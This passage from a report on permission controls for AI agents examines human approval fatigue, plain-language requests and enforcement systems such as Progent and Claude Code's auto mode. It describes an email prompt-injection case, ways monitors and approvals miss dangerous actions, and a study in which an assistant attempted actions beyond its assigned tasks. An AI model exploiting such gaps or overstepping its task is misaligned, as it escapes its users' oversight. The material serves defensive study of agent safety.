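Whether a permission is necessary is hard to judge because it depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records on the office's own computers, and the other sends a larger set of records to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan but not for the task, since the first plan would also produce the report. A monitor that examines only the second plan would find no unnecessary permissions.

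Drafters can replace some of these limits with conditions that a program can test. For example, "delete nothing important" could become "delete nothing without a backup". The new rule will protect some worthless files and allow an agent to delete a file whose backup is damaged.

### Asking a person

When a program can't decide, it can hold the action and ask somebody. This works only if people read the request, and there is little good evidence that they do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, looked at five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving a stream of requests and relying on a reviewing model they have little or no control over.

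Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. About 17 percent refused when the change came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests.

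The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. But neither point explains why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which is more plausibly due to fatigue or habit.

Developers' own accounts point the same way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough. (It may be that heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests.)

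Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

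Plainer wording helps people understand a request, but it may not make them refuse it. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Every request described the action in everyday language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to decide on all 18 still approved 40 percent of the seven extra actions, and 12 of 34 let the assistant read private messages.

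Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a user is free to extend a task. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would call overreach. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32 percent. No real money or messages were involved.

Another group in Yan's study wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67 percent of the extra actions the assistant asked about. That rate is not quite comparable with the other group's, because people who chose "never" weren't asked about those actions. But the rule-writing group as a whole also blocked fewer of the extra actions, 40 percent against 60 percent in the group that decided on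 everything. Assignment was not fully random, because late recruits all went into the rule-writing group.

If people have limited attention for questions, a system should ask only about the cases that matter and describe the effects of the action. Almost anyone would approve "Send the summary to `project-team`?" "Send the summary to eleven people, one of them at another company?" at least includes the fact the manager needs, though the monitor can ask this only if it has expanded the mailing list. People may also engage more with larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3 percent of its individual requests. However, they may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is unsafe.

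### Enforcement systems and their results

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and the values in the call, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then checks whether each change adds permissions. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but changes that add them need approval.

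In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Another email in the inbox contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger. If that instruction fools the model that writes the rules, the model may propose permission to send email. The solver will identify this as a new permission, and the user can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and chat tasks while attackers plant such instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The researchers report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, they approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every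 new permission, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes needed approval, which should reduce fatigue. However, a reviewer in an experiment is probably more alert than an office worker would be.

Progent would not have stopped the summary from reaching the consultant. It can restrict the mail tool to the address `project-team`, but the call would contain that address and be allowed. Progent also can't check tools that are built into the agent when it runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools.

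Two related systems differ mainly in where the rules come from. In AgentSpec, people write rules that particular events trigger. Zhou and Zhang note that such a system can enforce only what its conditions can express and its monitor can observe. In Conseca, a separate model writes a policy for each request, and an ordinary program then enforces it. According to Sharma and Grossman, the model receives only trusted information, such as the user's request, so that a malicious web page can't influence the policy.

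Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, uses a model to judge each action, so it can take harm and context into account but gives no guarantee. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a human reviewer behind the automatic check would have added little. In a separate test, after improvements, it missed 7 percent of attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

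| System | Test | Violations | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, with planted instructions | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Maintained, according to Shi and colleagues |
| Progent | ASB, with planted instructions | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Comparable to no protection |
| Auto mode | One dangerous command per coding session | Blocked 89%, against 13.6% for people | Business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes |
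| Users' own rules in Yan's study | Seven extra actions in a simulated day | Blocked 40%, against 60% when people decided on every action | Completion of required actions stayed high |

The 25 percent doesn't show that auto mode caused the extra work, because the customers chose to adopt it and may have been heavier users already.

The tests also vary widely in difficulty. Forwarding an inbox to a stranger requires a tool or a recipient that the task doesn't need, so a narrow rule can exclude it. The extra actions in Yan's study were closer to what the user had asked for. An assistant that may pay for a ride to the airport can use the same permission to add $12 of travel insurance. A rule could limit payments to the ride company or to the price of the ride, but someone would have to think of that before the trip.
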